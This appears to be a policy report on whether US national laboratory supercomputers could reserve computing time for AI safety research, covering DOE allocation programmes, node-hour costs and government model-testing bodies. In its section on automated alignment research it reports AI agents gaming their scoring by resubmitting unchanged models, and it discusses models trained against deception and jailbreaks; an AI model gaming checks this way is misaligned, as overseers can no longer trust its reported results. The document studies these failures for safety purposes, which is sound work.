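# Competition for national laboratory computing among AI safety, scientific discovery and defense

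## National laboratory computers and the idea of reserving time for safety

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, a handful of which run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Scientists use these machines to simulate climates, materials and fusion plasmas, and weapons designers use them to check that ageing nuclear warheads would still work. More recently the department has been using them for artificial intelligence, mainly through the Genesis Mission, the government's AI-for-science programme. Bracken, in *Nuclear weapons risk analysis, procurement and more*, found that AI work continued undiminished at some laboratories even while the government proposed cutting billions of dollars from the whole system.

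AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and to measure their dangers. Some of it needs the same hardware as science and defense, and one way to provide that would be to reserve a stated share of the national laboratories' computing for safety research. How such a share would fare against demand from science and defense depends a good deal on who owns the computers and who decides what runs on them.

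### One department, two missions

Ten of the Department of Energy's laboratories answer to its Office of Science, which pays for basic research and runs the big open computers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Argonne near Chicago and Lawrence Berkeley in California. Researchers from universities and companies can compete for time on these open machines, mainly through two programmes, INCITE and ALCC. Three laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, answer to the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons. The other four, including Idaho National Laboratory, belong to offices responsible for particular energy sources or for cleaning up old weapons sites. Universities and companies manage nearly all of the laboratories under contract.

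The combination of weapons work and civilian research goes back to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 1946 Congress put weapons and civilian nuclear research under a single Atomic Energy Commission, and the Department of Energy inherited both when Congress created it in 1977. After security scandals at the weapons laboratories in the late 1990s, Congress set up the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) as a partly self-governing agency inside the department.

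Computing then brought the weapons programme and the Office of Science closer. The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in 1992 and has since relied on simulation, which made the weapons programme one of the world's biggest buyers of supercomputers. The Office of Science wants much the same machines for physics and chemistry, and the two have bought together. Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Livermore are similar machines from the same manufacturer. The two still do a lot separately. When the Office of Science released a set of AI coding tools for scientists in 2026, the ten contributors listed in Black Engineer's *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research* included none of the weapons laboratories.

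Reserving computer time for safety is complicated because hardware that suits open science usually suits weapons work too, and the same cabinet secretary is responsible for both.

### Hours, networks and two kinds of research

A supercomputer consists of thousands of nodes, each roughly a powerful server with several processors. The laboratories award time in node-hours, and one node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. A job that occupies 100 nodes for ten hours uses 1,000 node-hours. An allocation is a project's award of node-hours on a particular machine for a set period, often a year. Nodes differ between machines, so a million node-hours on an old computer may provide far less computing than a million on its successor.

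A classified network is isolated and open only to people with security clearances. Moving a machine onto one ends its use for open research, which would shut out most university groups that work on AI safety. But some safety work needs a classified network, because testing whether a model can reveal weapons secrets involves those secrets.

Safety research includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluations (measuring what a model can and will do) and training methods meant to make models behave as intended. For example, a team might ask a chatbot a few hundred medical questions, ask them again with a hint that the user believes a wrong answer, and count how often the chatbot switches to that answer. This test takes a modest amount of computing.

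In automated alignment research, AI agents do much of the work of proposing, running and analysing experiments. Suppose the team asks a group of agents to make the same chatbot give way less often. One agent tries new training examples and another changes the reward used in training. Each retrains a copy of the chatbot, repeats the questions and starts again from whatever worked. People check the best results. Because the number of experiments no longer depends mainly on how many researchers the team employs, computing becomes a main input. Most of the case for a large reservation rests on this kind of research.

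### What a reservation could consist of

A promise of computing for safety can mean money, hours on a shared machine, or a whole machine.

Money is the most flexible option because its holder can buy time from a laboratory or a commercial cloud, or buy processors outright, and can change supplier as the technology changes. But federal money comes through an appropriation, which Congress grants to an agency for a stated purpose and period, and someone has to secure a new one when it runs out. A new safety programme would also have trouble starting under a continuing resolution, the stopgap law that keeps agencies at the previous year's funding, because such laws generally bar new activities.

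Reserving time on a shared computer requires little new money. A laboratory could promise safety researchers 5 percent of the node-hours on its largest computer without changing its staff, power supply or software. This would leave less time for other scientific research. The laboratory will also probably retire the computer within a decade, and the promise will lapse unless it carries over to the next one.

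Safety researchers with a whole machine could set their own queue, security rules and software, but they would have a single valuable asset that another programme might want. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, moved to a classified network in 2025 and by that August was running OpenAI's reasoning models for national security research, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025).

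Any reservation protects safety research better if it comes with a ring-fence, meaning a rule that stops anyone from moving the reserved time to other purposes. Suppose a laboratory has promised safety researchers a million node-hours for the year, and in June the department wants half of them for an urgent weapons calculation. Without a ring-fence, the laboratory's director could agree immediately. A ring-fence would require the director to get consent from someone else, perhaps Congress or an outside board, or would prohibit the transfer entirely. The rule also needs a precise definition of safety research. Otherwise an office under pressure could count other work as safety, such as building AI tools for network defense.

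### Who tests AI models for the government

The main civilian body is small and sits outside the Department of Energy. It began as the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The latest name follows an executive order of late September 2026 that has agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

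By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The agreements were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give the center models with weakened or removed safeguards so that evaluators can test the models' underlying capabilities.

One recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, which Scale AI built under a research agreement with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 leading models answered correctly about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases, and the researchers found no sign that models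 refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Testing of this sort doesn't need a supercomputer, since one answer per question from each model comes to around 18,000 answers, which ordinary commercial access to the models could handle.

The center could hardly afford a supercomputer. Frontier cost around $600 million. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The Associated Press also reported that the center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its evaluations, and that the government recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report from The Information that three senior officials will move there. Some observers told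 the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the center more money. For now, the center would be the most obvious choice to manage computing time reserved for safety, but it has little money and its chain of command is unsettled.

The center's computing ties to the national laboratories are weak. The TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security, can take part in the center's tests. When the AI Safety Institute set up the taskforce in 2024, its members included the Department of Energy and ten of the laboratories. This arrangement brings in experts, but no public account of it mentions an award of node-hours. Edwards notes that the company agreements allow testing in classified environments but does not name a host for that testing.

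The safety center's parent agency already has a formal agreement with the Office of Science, which owns the big open machines. The agreement, which NIST (2026) announced in August, concerns the Genesis Mission. NIST lists biotechnology, quantum science and materials as areas of cooperation, along with two projects of its own: AI agents for manufacturing, beginning with drones, and AI agents that detect and repair cyberattacks on infrastructure. Safety testing of AI models is not on the list, though the two agencies are discussing further areas.

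### Nuclear risk, and whose computers

NNSA has the clearest safety task within the Department of Energy. The department's *AI*, an undated page on its national security work, describes NNSA as leading the government's tests of frontier models (the most capable ones) for nuclear and radiological risk. This arrangement makes sense because company staff mostly lack clearances and can't tell whether a model's answer comes close to a real secret, while NNSA's specialists can. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA was already testing Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic later worked with NNSA and the laboratories to build a filter that separates worrying from harmless conversations about nuclear matters. The filter was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests, and the company now runs it on real traffic.

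The little public evidence available suggests that NNSA runs these tests on machines other than its own supercomputers. According to a published summary of WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, NNSA tested Claude on Top Secret servers from Amazon's cloud business, which the Department of Energy already had. A second-hand summary is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a funding award described in *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, granted NNSA $28.4 million partly because limited AI infrastructure was preventing rapid evaluation of models for nuclear threats. The money also has to cover a wildfire monitoring system and a radiation assessment tool. An agency can evidently own some of the largest computers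 in the world and still lack usable capacity for testing AI models, presumably because those computers are set up differently and used for other work.

The legal basis is not very secure either. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 directed the Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA, to build up rapid testing for nuclear risk. President Trump rescinded and replaced that memorandum in June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is addressed to the Secretary of Energy among others, but Small Wars Journal does not list the Secretary among the officials given tasks with deadlines. A statute would be harder to undo than a memorandum, and in July members of both parties introduced a House bill that would direct NNSA to set up a nuclear evaluation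 programme for AI, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026).

The newest federal testing effort has been assigned to an intelligence agency. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use a classified benchmark to decide which models have cyber capabilities serious enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to selected partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order provides no computing and assigns no role to the Department of Energy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, and proposes independent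 assessors. All the candidates it names are research centers with Defense Department contracts, and none are energy laboratories.

Laboratory staff do some testing for the department's own purposes. At Livermore they helped build Mjölnir, a platform where power companies and others can upload AI models and attack them to find weaknesses (FedScoop, *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*). Sandia's STAISYS project tests AI in simulated energy systems (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*). Both projects can fairly be called safety research, but they also serve the security of the power grid, and neither gives safety researchers a general share of computing.

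### Whether a reservation exists

As of December 2026, no national laboratory computing appears to be reserved specifically for AI safety research. The main page of the Genesis programme, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), describes the programme's challenges, platform and partnerships but does not mention such a reservation, and neither the executive order on frontier models nor NIST's agreement with the Office of Science creates one. It is hard to be certain that none exists, because a laboratory director could be setting hours aside informally and classified work might include something similar. Such an arrangement would be easy to end, since nobody outside could see it.

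Two announcements in the autumn of 2026 might have changed the situation. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking others, Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Published accounts of the accord do not mention public computing.

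The Super Intelligence Force followed on October 4, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It will coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not operate as a research laboratory, and accounts of its charter describe no budget for computing. It has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, which makes the report due at the start of February 2027, counting from the announcement. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the force will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents under existing authorities. It could recommend computing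 for safety research, but Congress would still have to approve any new money.

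## How large a safety reservation would be and what it could run

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to reserve a fixed share of a national laboratory's supercomputer for AI safety research. The nearest proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would expand the government's model-testing center into a much larger one, called CAISI+, with dedicated high-security computing inside the Department of Commerce. It would evaluate models for catastrophic risks, send emergency assessments to the president and do research on reliability and security. Setting it up would cost $155 million to $275 million, and running it would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, compared with the $10 million the current center receives. The running costs presumably include staff as well as computers, so they don't translate directly into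 hours of computing.

An earlier, broader plan came from the NAIRR Task Force (2023), which Congress set up to plan a national AI computing resource for researchers. It listed AI safety among the fields that would benefit, but that didn't guarantee the field any computing time. The Department of Energy later agreed to supply computing to a pilot version of the resource. Since neither plan sets aside part of a laboratory machine for safety, this section assumes a reservation of 5 percent of Frontier, a convenient size for a worked example.

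### Five percent of Frontier

According to the Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals* for 2026–27, ALCC will have about 20 million node-hours to award on Frontier, and its share of each machine is between 10 and 30 percent. If 20 million node-hours is the full 30 percent, the whole machine supplies about 67 million a year, and a 5 percent safety reservation would be about 3.3 million.

The assumption fits the size of the machine fairly well. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide* lists 9,856 nodes, which would supply 86 million node-hours if they all ran all year. A total of 67 million is 77 percent of that, which seems reasonable given maintenance and broken nodes. ALCC's share also can't be much below 30 percent, because at 20 percent the machine would have to supply 100 million node-hours, more than its physical maximum. Five percent of that maximum is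 4.3 million, so the real figure is between 3.3 and 4.3 million, probably nearer the bottom.

A reservation of that size would equal roughly three large INCITE awards. For 2026, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reported awards on Frontier of 1.23 million node-hours for simulating a protein on the surface of HIV, 1.1 million for a fusion plant design and 470,000 for a study of the gas between galaxies. INCITE accepted 75 of 143 proposals that year. Anyone proposing a safety reservation should therefore expect to be asked which three such projects would not get computing time.

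Each Frontier node has four AMD MI250X processors, so the reservation's 3.3 million node-hours equal about 13 million MI250X-hours. Frontier's software treats each MI250X as two GPUs, so the reservation could also accurately be described as 27 million GPU-hours. The MI250X is old by AI standards. By the manufacturers' peak figures for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI training, it performs 383 trillion operations a second, compared with about 990 trillion for an Nvidia H100. At those speeds, the reservation is equivalent to about 5.2 million H100-hours, or 590 H100s running all year. If an H100-hour costs $2.50 (an assumption, since prices fluctuate), buying the same computing commercially would cost about $13 million a year.

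The same share of a newer machine could provide more computing. Equinox, one of the Genesis Mission's machines, will have about 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, so 5 percent would be about 500. Frontier has almost four times as many processors, but a Blackwell GPU is nearly six times as fast at peak as Frontier's MI250X. Assuming equal downtime, 5 percent of Equinox would provide about one and a half times as much AI computing as 5 percent of Frontier. A promise of 5 percent therefore doesn't specify how much computing safety researchers would get unless it names the machine.

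Either share is tiny compared with a frontier AI company's computing capacity. Slides from an Argonne National Laboratory (2025) training course list Frontier's power as 29 megawatts, so 5 percent would be about 1.5 megawatts. The largest company data centres each draw hundreds of megawatts, and their newer chips do more computation per watt. The reservation would be well under 1 percent of one such site's computing capacity. It could not support safety research that requires training a frontier model, but much safety research doesn't require that.

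### What AI agents did with a few GPUs

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on what these hours could produce. The experiments covered ten kinds of model misbehavior for which public tests already existed, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each kind, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the failure out of a small open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) with between 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

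An agent read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing how it performed. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200, and a separate program scored it. The agent repeated this process with new ideas for up to 48 hours.

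For each test, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(trained model's score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests. Because a geometric mean multiplies the fractions together, a method scored zero overall if a single test showed no improvement.

On all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement also held when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

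The comparison with human researchers is weak because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky ones (as Chen and colleagues acknowledge). The trained models also got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost abilities missed this because its tests were too small to distinguish such drops from noise. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic, whose models served as the research agents, the code monitors and the judges of the open-ended safety audits.

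Chen and colleagues then scaled up the experiment. Twelve agents, each with eight H100s, worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve did the same on one with 72 billion. This time the agents had to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once without making the model refuse harmless requests. An automated auditor rated each version from 1 to 10, with lower being safer. The average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. Each group of twelve agents used about 16,000 H100-hours, not counting the GPUs that did the scoring.

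### What the reservation would buy

The table converts this work into Frontier node-hours and adds a more expensive item, training a model from scratch.

| Work | Frontier node-hours | How many fit in 3.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Training for all 1,601 methods in the small-model experiments of Chen and colleagues | about 500 | about 6,400 |
| One week-long run with 12 agents on a 72-billion-parameter model | about 10,000 | about 320 |
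| Training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens | about 25,000 | about 130 |

The first two rows leave out scoring and assume that AMD chips reach the same fraction of their peak speed as Nvidia chips. If they reach only half that fraction, the number of week-long runs falls to 160. The last row uses the standard approximation that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of one). The total is 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.2 × 10²² operations, which would take about 100,000 hours on an MI250X running at 30 percent of its peak speed.

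Training models with deliberate flaws, so that researchers can practise finding and fixing them, falls between the first and last rows. Training a bad habit into a small model probably takes about as much computing as training one out, which took half an hour on one GPU. Some researchers may want the flaw to arise during the model's original training, which is more realistic but takes far more computing. The reservation could support quite a few of these training runs, but only for small models.

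Interpretability work on open-weight models would fit comfortably within a safety reservation. A Frontier node has 512 gigabytes of GPU memory. A model with 72 billion parameters needs about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a single node can hold it and still have plenty of memory for recording its internal activity. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least four nodes. Some of this work also takes little computing time. In the main sycophancy experiment by Chen and colleagues, 74 percent of the agents' methods used activation steering, which finds the internal pattern associated with a behaviour and pushes the model away from it. Those methods had the same half-hour training limit as all the others.

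The reservation would supply about 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations a year at 30 percent of peak speed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated that the whole NAIRR pilot allocated about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The two estimates may assume different efficiencies, but 5 percent of one laboratory machine would clearly be a large amount of computing by the standards of publicly funded AI research.

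Safety researchers would need to run many experiments like those published so far to use that much computing, and running the same experiments for longer doesn't look very promising. The week-long run on the 72-billion-parameter model stopped improving on its third day. In the small-model experiments on deception, a middling method did about as well in the open-ended audit as the winner (5.4 against 5.7, within the margin of error). Chen and colleagues warn that they audited too few methods to be sure that the gains flatten.

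More varied experiments look like a better use of the hours. In a trial with three teams of eight agents, each team worked on a single jailbreak test, and the winning methods improved results on that test but on average did almost nothing on tests the team hadn't worked on. Covering more tests, more kinds of failure and larger models would use up computing quickly. Studying failures that only appear when a model works on its own for days would too, because each attempted fix would need many long trial runs. Demand for 3.3 million node-hours is therefore plausible within a few years, but it depends on research that mostly hasn't happened yet.

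Some safety research wouldn't go much faster with more computing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment involves important tasks where neither people nor AI agents can reliably tell good work from bad. Even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could then produce a convincing case that a model is safe, with serious errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures with ready-made tests, but they still caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. A reservation would probably need to use some of its hours to check the agents' work, and it would need skilled people for the checks that computers can't do.

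### What would fit badly

The models that matter most for safety are mostly closed, meaning that companies keep the parameters secret. Laboratory rules don't forbid bringing such a model to Frontier. INCITE doesn't treat a project as proprietary just because its input data is, so a company could supply a model without paying for computer time if the results were open. Security is the bigger obstacle. The open computing centers protect their systems to the government's "moderate" standard and warn that they "cannot guarantee zero risks" to stored data, so a company is unlikely to put its most valuable asset there.

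This rules out some of the most interesting work. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score reached 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Outsiders couldn't repeat this on Frontier without the unreleased model. They could test similar ideas on open-weight models, but the results might not carry over.

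Software is a smaller problem. Most AI researchers write for Nvidia chips using Nvidia's CUDA system, whereas Frontier has AMD chips and Aurora, at Argonne, has Intel ones. AMD's equivalent, HIP, is very similar to CUDA, and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility provides tools for converting code. But small differences can spoil an experiment. Frontier's MI250X chips round certain very small numbers to zero in one common 16-bit format, which can stop a model from training properly, so Oak Ridge recommends a different format. Code hand-tuned for Nvidia chips may also run slowly until it is retuned.

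Perlmutter, at Lawrence Berkeley, has Nvidia A100s, so it avoids the conversion. One call for AI projects there offers up to 10,000 GPU node-hours, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. Each node has four A100s, so that is equivalent to around 13,000 H100-hours, slightly less than one of the week-long runs would use.

Scheduling would cause more trouble. Frontier runs jobs in batches, and Oak Ridge gives priority to very large jobs because the Department of Energy wants the machine used for work that smaller machines can't do. A job on 91 nodes or fewer can run for at most two hours in the ordinary queue. A separate queue accepts jobs of up to 64 nodes and 24 hours, but each user can run only one job in it at a time. A week-long run with 12 agents would need about 62 nodes, so it would just fit in this queue, but it would have to be split into seven consecutive jobs with a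 wait of unknown length between them.

Projects can ask Oak Ridge to reserve a block of nodes, but Oak Ridge cancels the reservation if less than half of the block is active for more than 30 minutes. Research agents could easily break this rule. In the small-model experiments, five agents produced roughly 150 scored methods in up to 48 hours, or one method per agent every 1.6 hours if the run lasted the full time. Training took half an hour of that, and scoring took up to another half hour. During the rest, the agent was reading, writing code or waiting for approval. Processors assigned to a single agent would therefore sit idle for at least a third of the time. Several teams could share the same nodes to keep them busy, but someone would have to manage the sharing.

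Someone would also have to bundle the projects together. Requests below 20 percent of an average award may be too small for INCITE, according to its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. Awards are typically 500,000 to 2 million node-hours, while a week-long agent run takes about 10,000. INCITE also discourages proposals that combine loosely related projects, which is more or less what a safety programme would do. The largest existing programme therefore doesn't suit this kind of work, which is an argument for a separate reservation.

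Finally, the agents themselves need computing. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent to use Claude on outside servers. At that price, 12 agents cost about $8,000 a week, and 320 such runs would cost $2.6 million a year, about a quarter of the testing center's budget. That excludes the cost of the Claude model that audits each new version in 548 conversations. Node-hours can't be used to pay for outside servers, so a reservation would also need some money. The laboratory could instead run open-weight agents on its own computers, but the agents need a model that responds at any hour for days at a time. Frontier's ordinary queues would keep interrupting that model, so the laboratory would have to keep some nodes permanently outside the queues.

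## How time is shared on the open science machines

Researchers who publish their results pay nothing for time on Frontier or Aurora, but they have to compete for it. Several programmes each control a share of the time on each machine, and each sets its own deadlines and chooses its own projects. Any time reserved for AI safety would have to come from at least one programme's share.

INCITE's share in the table below comes from *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering*, by the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), and ALCC's comes from the Department of Energy. The figure for Perlmutter comes from *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*, an undated page by the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), which runs that machine at Berkeley. The discretionary share is what remains after INCITE and ALCC.

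| Route | Share | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% of Frontier and Aurora | An awards committee, after peer review |
| ALCC | 10% to 30% of Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter | Department of Energy officials, after peer review |
| Discretionary time | Roughly 10% to 30% of Frontier and Aurora | The directors of each computing facility |
| Mission science | About 80% of Perlmutter | Programme managers in the Office of Science |

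### From proposal to first job

Suppose a university team wants to train deception out of open-weight models of several sizes and needs 700,000 node-hours on Frontier, about the average INCITE award there. The team would probably begin by asking Oak Ridge, which accepts requests year-round, for a little discretionary time. It would use this to adapt its code to Frontier's AMD chips and measure how well the code runs on many nodes at once, because INCITE's reviewers want evidence of both.

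Applications for INCITE's 2027 awards were due June 15, 2026. Review takes about four months. Panels of international experts, one for each scientific discipline, judge the research, and staff at the computing facilities judge whether the team is technically ready. The awards committee then uses both assessments to pick the winners. INCITE (2025) announced the previous round's winners on November 17, for awards starting in January.

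If the same timetable holds, the team will run its first full-size job about six and a half months after the deadline. By January, the open-weight models the team chose in June may well have successors, and the team may want to change its plan.

If the INCITE committee rejects the team's proposal in November, the team can apply to ALCC. The last ALCC cycle accepted proposals from November 17, 2025 to January 26, 2026, with decisions due by May 29 and awards beginning on July 1, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. On that schedule, the team would start work more than a year after it first applied to INCITE.

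A successful team can't rely on INCITE for long. Awards last one to three years, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's page *allocation programs and awards*. Of the first 65 projects in INCITE's 2026 list, which is alphabetical by title, 16 are renewals, and they hold about 26 percent of the group's hours. The rest went to new projects, so a safety programme that depended on INCITE would have to keep winning against new applicants.

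### How oversubscribed INCITE is

Applicants submitted 143 proposals for 2026, requesting more than 141 million node-hours across Frontier, Aurora and Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne. Of these, 75 received awards. This 52 percent success rate is higher than that of most federal research grants, though the need to show working code probably discourages weak applicants.

The announcement doesn't give the total hours awarded, but the award list allows a fairly good estimate. The first 65 projects received 33.2 million node-hours on Frontier, 24.2 million on Aurora and 2.0 million on Polaris, a total of about 59.3 million. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility gives figures for two more, studies of turbomachinery and weather extremes, which bring the total to 61 million for 67 projects. If the remaining eight are of average size, INCITE awarded about 68 million node-hours in total.

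Researchers therefore asked for about 2.1 node-hours for every one they received. The ratio would be at most about 2.3 even if the last eight projects got almost nothing. This calculation counts a node-hour the same on every machine, as INCITE does when it adds up the requests.

It is hard to tell how much useful work goes undone. Some applicants presumably ask for more than they need because they expect a cut. Others ask for less than they could use because they know the size of a typical award, and some don't apply at all.

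Taking 5 percent of Frontier's time from INCITE's share would raise the ratio from about 2.1 to 2.2. The loss would be small if it were spread over every project, but in practice it would probably fall on a few rejected applicants.

### Time that officials can direct

The Department of Energy has more control over ALCC than over INCITE. For 2026–27, it expected ALCC to have 20 million node-hours on Frontier, 16 million on Aurora, 3.5 million on Perlmutter and 1 million on Polaris. The year before, it awarded over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Department of Energy Awards 38 Million Node-Hours of Computing Time* (2025).

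Outside experts review ALCC proposals, but an internal working group chooses which to accept. Its members are the ALCC programme manager, other programme managers from across the department, and the leaders of Advanced Scientific Computing Research, the part of the Office of Science that pays for the machines. The group considers "agency/office priorities" alongside the reviews. Applicants don't need the department's sponsorship.

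The department could therefore give safety research substantial computing time without a new law or programme. It would only need to tell the working group that safety is a priority and receive some good proposals. Later officials could drop the priority just as easily, and outsiders might not notice until the next list of awards.

Discretionary time is even more flexible. These awards are generally small and let users test and develop code, but a facility can also use them to advance its own strategic goals, according to the DOE Office of Science's *FAQ Detail*. If INCITE and ALCC both take their maximum shares of Frontier, about 6.7 million node-hours a year remain. Reserving 5 percent of Frontier's total time for AI safety would use half of that. The director would then have much less computing time to give new users for preparing their code, which is how many INCITE projects begin.

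Argonne also has a programme called APEX, which provides computing time and help from laboratory staff and postdoctoral researchers. It is for teams that apply AI to scientific problems, so most safety research wouldn't qualify. But the combination would suit safety researchers, many of whom have never used a machine like Aurora and would otherwise spend months learning how.

New machines don't necessarily follow the usual division of time. Oak Ridge opened Lux in November 2026, and about half of its 3.5 million yearly node-hours will go to the Genesis Mission and the rest to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. Reserving a share of INCITE or ALCC time for AI safety would therefore apparently provide no time on Lux.

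### Separate pools at Berkeley

Most of Perlmutter's time belongs to the six programme offices of the Office of Science, which cover fields such as fusion and nuclear physics, and to a programme for small businesses. Each has its own pool of hours. Applicants choose which office should judge their proposal, and if it succeeds, that office awards hours from its pool.

The remaining time goes to ALCC and a director's reserve, which each get about 10 percent. NERSC staff, not the programme offices, judge proposals for exploratory work, education and the director's reserve. The process is faster than INCITE's. Applications for 2026 closed on October 6, 2025, and the allocation year began three and a half months later, on January 21.

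Separate pools protect small fields, because a fusion researcher competes mainly with other fusion researchers and a sudden rise in demand from climate modellers doesn't automatically reduce the fusion pool. AI safety has no programme office, so a safety team would probably apply to Advanced Scientific Computing Research and compete with mathematicians and computer scientists. The team would also have to show that its work supports the mission of the Office of Science.

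This arrangement would be fairly easy to extend to AI safety research. The Office of Science could create another pool of hours, appoint a programme manager to run it and let safety researchers compete for time. Whoever sets the pool's size each year could still cut it, but the manager would notice and have a reason to complain.

### Whether a safety project could win time

None of the first 65 projects on INCITE's 2026 list is an AI safety project. The closest is AuroraGPT, which is building large language models for science. Its team, led by Rick Stevens of Argonne, received 3 million node-hours on Aurora and 75,000 on Polaris, the largest award of the 65. The team plans models ranging from 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters, and will use reinforcement learning to produce "aligned chat-based interfaces". Alignment here seems to mean making a model follow scientists' instructions,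 and the team will evaluate the models on scientific tasks. Nothing in the project's summary concerns deception or dangerous abilities.

Another project overlaps slightly with interpretability. A team led by Silvia Crivelli at Lawrence Berkeley received 700,000 node-hours on Frontier and 100,000 on Aurora to train a 100-billion-parameter model on veterans' health records. The main purpose is to predict which patients are at risk of suicide or frailty, but the team will also develop ways to explain the model's behaviour to doctors.

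INCITE announces only the winners, so these results don't show that reviewers reject safety research. Safety teams may never have applied. The 2025 round covered subjects from drug discovery to "large language models for science", according to Argonne National Laboratory's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 81 high-impact projects*, so work on language models has been acceptable for at least two years.

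Daniel Jacobson's team at Oak Ridge received 750,000 node-hours on Frontier through INCITE to retrain LLaMA 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter open-weight model, on networks of genes and proteins and then improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning. A safety team could use much the same techniques on the same model to make it more honest. But Jacobson's team expects to produce discoveries in biology, which a scientific review panel can easily appreciate.

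Research with military uses also gets time on the open machines. A Stanford team received 800,000 node-hours on Frontier to study air inlets for an engine layout that designers are considering for future military aircraft. A Purdue team is using Aurora and Polaris to simulate the airflow around a hypersonic vehicle that the Army uses as a reference design, and plans to share the data publicly. So safety researchers would compete with some defense work even on machines that have never run anything classified.

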